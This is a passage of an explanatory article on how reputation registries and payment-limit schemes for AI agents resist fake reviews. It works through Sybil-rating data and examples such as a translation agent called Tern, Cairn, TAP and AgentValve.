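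The behaviour of the largest groups is unlikely to be a coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70, which would be an odd way to promote an agent. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of this activity may come from programs that fill the registry for a purpose other than promotion. The study doesn't establish why the ratings were written, or whether any client lost money as a result.

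### The case for leaving scores to others

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard and revised the paper in response, but they don't describe the team's comments. The version of the standard on Ethereum's site already acknowledges the main problem, that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents. The team expects others to build services that judge the reviewers. On this view, the registry's job is to publish the raw ratings in one format.

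Singh adds that critics of a single official score feared it would invite manipulation and give too much power to whoever calculated it. Services can now weigh the same ratings differently, and clients can choose which service to use. This is a reasonable division of labour, but Xiong and colleagues note that services to judge the reviewers have yet to emerge. The contract requires clients to name the reviewers they want to count, which helps only clients who know which reviewers to trust. A household agent that has never hired a translator could name every reviewer on the list, and would get an average inflated by the ratings Tern's developer paid for.

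### Testing the repairs on Tern

The researchers recommend a fixed unit and range for each tag, a built-in summary that resists extreme values, evidence of a real job, a cost for reviewers that rises with their influence, and a limit on the combined weight of accounts with a common funder. The table below applies some of these recommendations to Tern's three honest ratings of 80 and three fake ratings of 100, assuming that each fake rating comes from a different account and that one person funded all three accounts.

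| Rule | Tern's score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 90 |
| Median | 90 |
| Average, with one rating per account | 90 |
| Average, with one rating per funder | 85 |
| Median, with one rating per funder | 80 |

The median protects against a single extreme rating, because an attacker needs about half of all ratings to control it. But Tern has so few ratings that three fake ones make up half. Only the last rule restores the honest score, and it depends on detecting that the fake accounts share a funder. A careful forger could fund each account from a different source, which would take more effort but might not cost much.

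Proof of payment would help if somebody checked it, but at present a reviewer can write anything in that field. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of ratings with a claimed proof, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. They want the contract to confirm that the reviewer paid the rated agent before rating it. This is hard to confirm because the payment record may not show which agent the money was for. Of the 669 ratings on Base with an x402 payment code, 668 pointed to payments into one shared account, which holds money for many agents until they finish their jobs.

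Even a verified payment may be a sham. Tern's developer could use a second account to pay Tern 50 cents, then leave a glowing review with a genuine receipt. He would get the 50 cents back and lose only the fees. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating. That would make fake reviews expensive, but someone would have to settle disputes, and honest clients might not want to tie up money to review a 50-cent translation.

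### What caution costs newcomers

Another approach is to give less weight to short track records. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up and rate the services they use. Cairn asks for evidence with each rating, gives old ratings less weight and discounts scores based on few ratings. In the simplest version of the model it builds on, an agent with s successes and f failures gets a score of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). With no failures, three successes give 80% and 300 give 99.7%. Chard tested Cairn in simulations with lying and colluding reviewers.

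Discounting old ratings also helps when there is no fraud. Singh points out that changing an agent's model can alter its behaviour overnight, so last month's ratings may no longer apply. An owner can also sell an agent's identity, along with its good reputation.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would make identities impossible to sell. It would also halve the quality score of an agent with one rating and give the full score only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings. Before bonuses and penalties, a new agent with four ratings averaging 80 would get 3,360 points, while an established one with 1,024 ratings averaging 60 would get 4,200. This rule would hurt honest newcomers most, because a forger could buy the missing 1,020 ratings for about $2.75 at Base's prices.

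### AgentValve's limits on payments

AgentValve, the October 2026 proposal by Zhang, Luo and Kate, replaces the public score with limits on how much agents can pay each other. Suppose the household agent paid a travel agent $40 and rated the job positively. AgentValve records that the household agent trusts the travel agent with $40. If the travel agent has paid Tern $20 and was also satisfied, the smallest limit on the chain from the household agent to Tern is $20, so the household agent can pay Tern up to $20 even though the two have never dealt with each other.

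Tern's developer can open 10,000 accounts that praise Tern, and the limit will still be $20. The extra accounts can raise it only if honest clients come to trust them. A $5 payment to Tern would work as follows:

1. A program outside the blockchain finds the chain, and AgentValve's smart contract checks it.
2. The contract transfers the $5 and sets aside $5 of each limit along the chain, so that no other payment can use it.
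3. If the household agent gives a positive rating, the contract frees the $5 on each link and adds a direct limit of $5 from the household agent to Tern.
4. If the rating is neutral, or the deadline passes without one, the contract only frees the limits.
5. If the rating is negative, both limits fall by $5 for good, to $35 and $15. The travel agent also loses some of the household agent's trust, because it was the link to Tern.

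An attacker could pose as a client and leave false complaints to destroy the limits between honest agents. AgentValve caps this damage at a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid honest agents. The multiple depends on the longest chain allowed.

In simulations, AgentValve's limit stayed the same whether an attacker used one fake account or 10,000. Two simpler policies, which set limits by counting positive ratings or adding up reported sales, let the attacker receive 10,000 times as much with 10,000 accounts as with one. These results follow almost directly from the design, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

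The simplest payment, to an agent the payer already trusts directly, costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum. That is roughly three times the cost of an ordinary transfer and 8% to 42% of the price of Tern's translation. At the same prices, a positive rating adds 1 to 7 cents, and a payment through a chain of eight links costs 11 to 56 cents. Zhang, Luo and Kate don't give prices for cheaper blockchains.

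A new agent has no clients who trust it yet, so it has to buy its first limit. When AgentValve starts, its operators choose a few accounts that everyone must assume are honest. A newcomer pays a non-refundable fee and gets an equal limit from one of these accounts, so it would have to pay $20 before taking a $20 job. A fraudster would have to pay as much for its first limit as it could then steal at one time. Tern could start with 50 cents and take one job at a time, since a positive rating frees the limit for the next client. But the scheme depends on the chosen accounts, which is awkward for a market that is supposed to work without a central operator.

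Clients also have to notice bad work before the deadline. If Tern mistranslated the deposit clause and the family found out only when they left the flat, AgentValve would already have counted the job as neutral and restored the limit. Tern could then do the same to the next client. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services. They also acknowledge that a malicious client can block other people's payments by repeatedly reserving limits and letting the deadline pass.

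The biggest practical obstacle may be that few agents have dealt with each other. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tested 100 payments between them. Even with the most generous settings, AgentValve allowed only half. Another 44 were impossible under any settings because the limits along the path were too small. In larger, denser artificial networks, it allowed almost all payments. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers went to someone the payer had paid before, so most everyday payments might still go through. Refusals would fall mainly on first purchases, which new agents need most.
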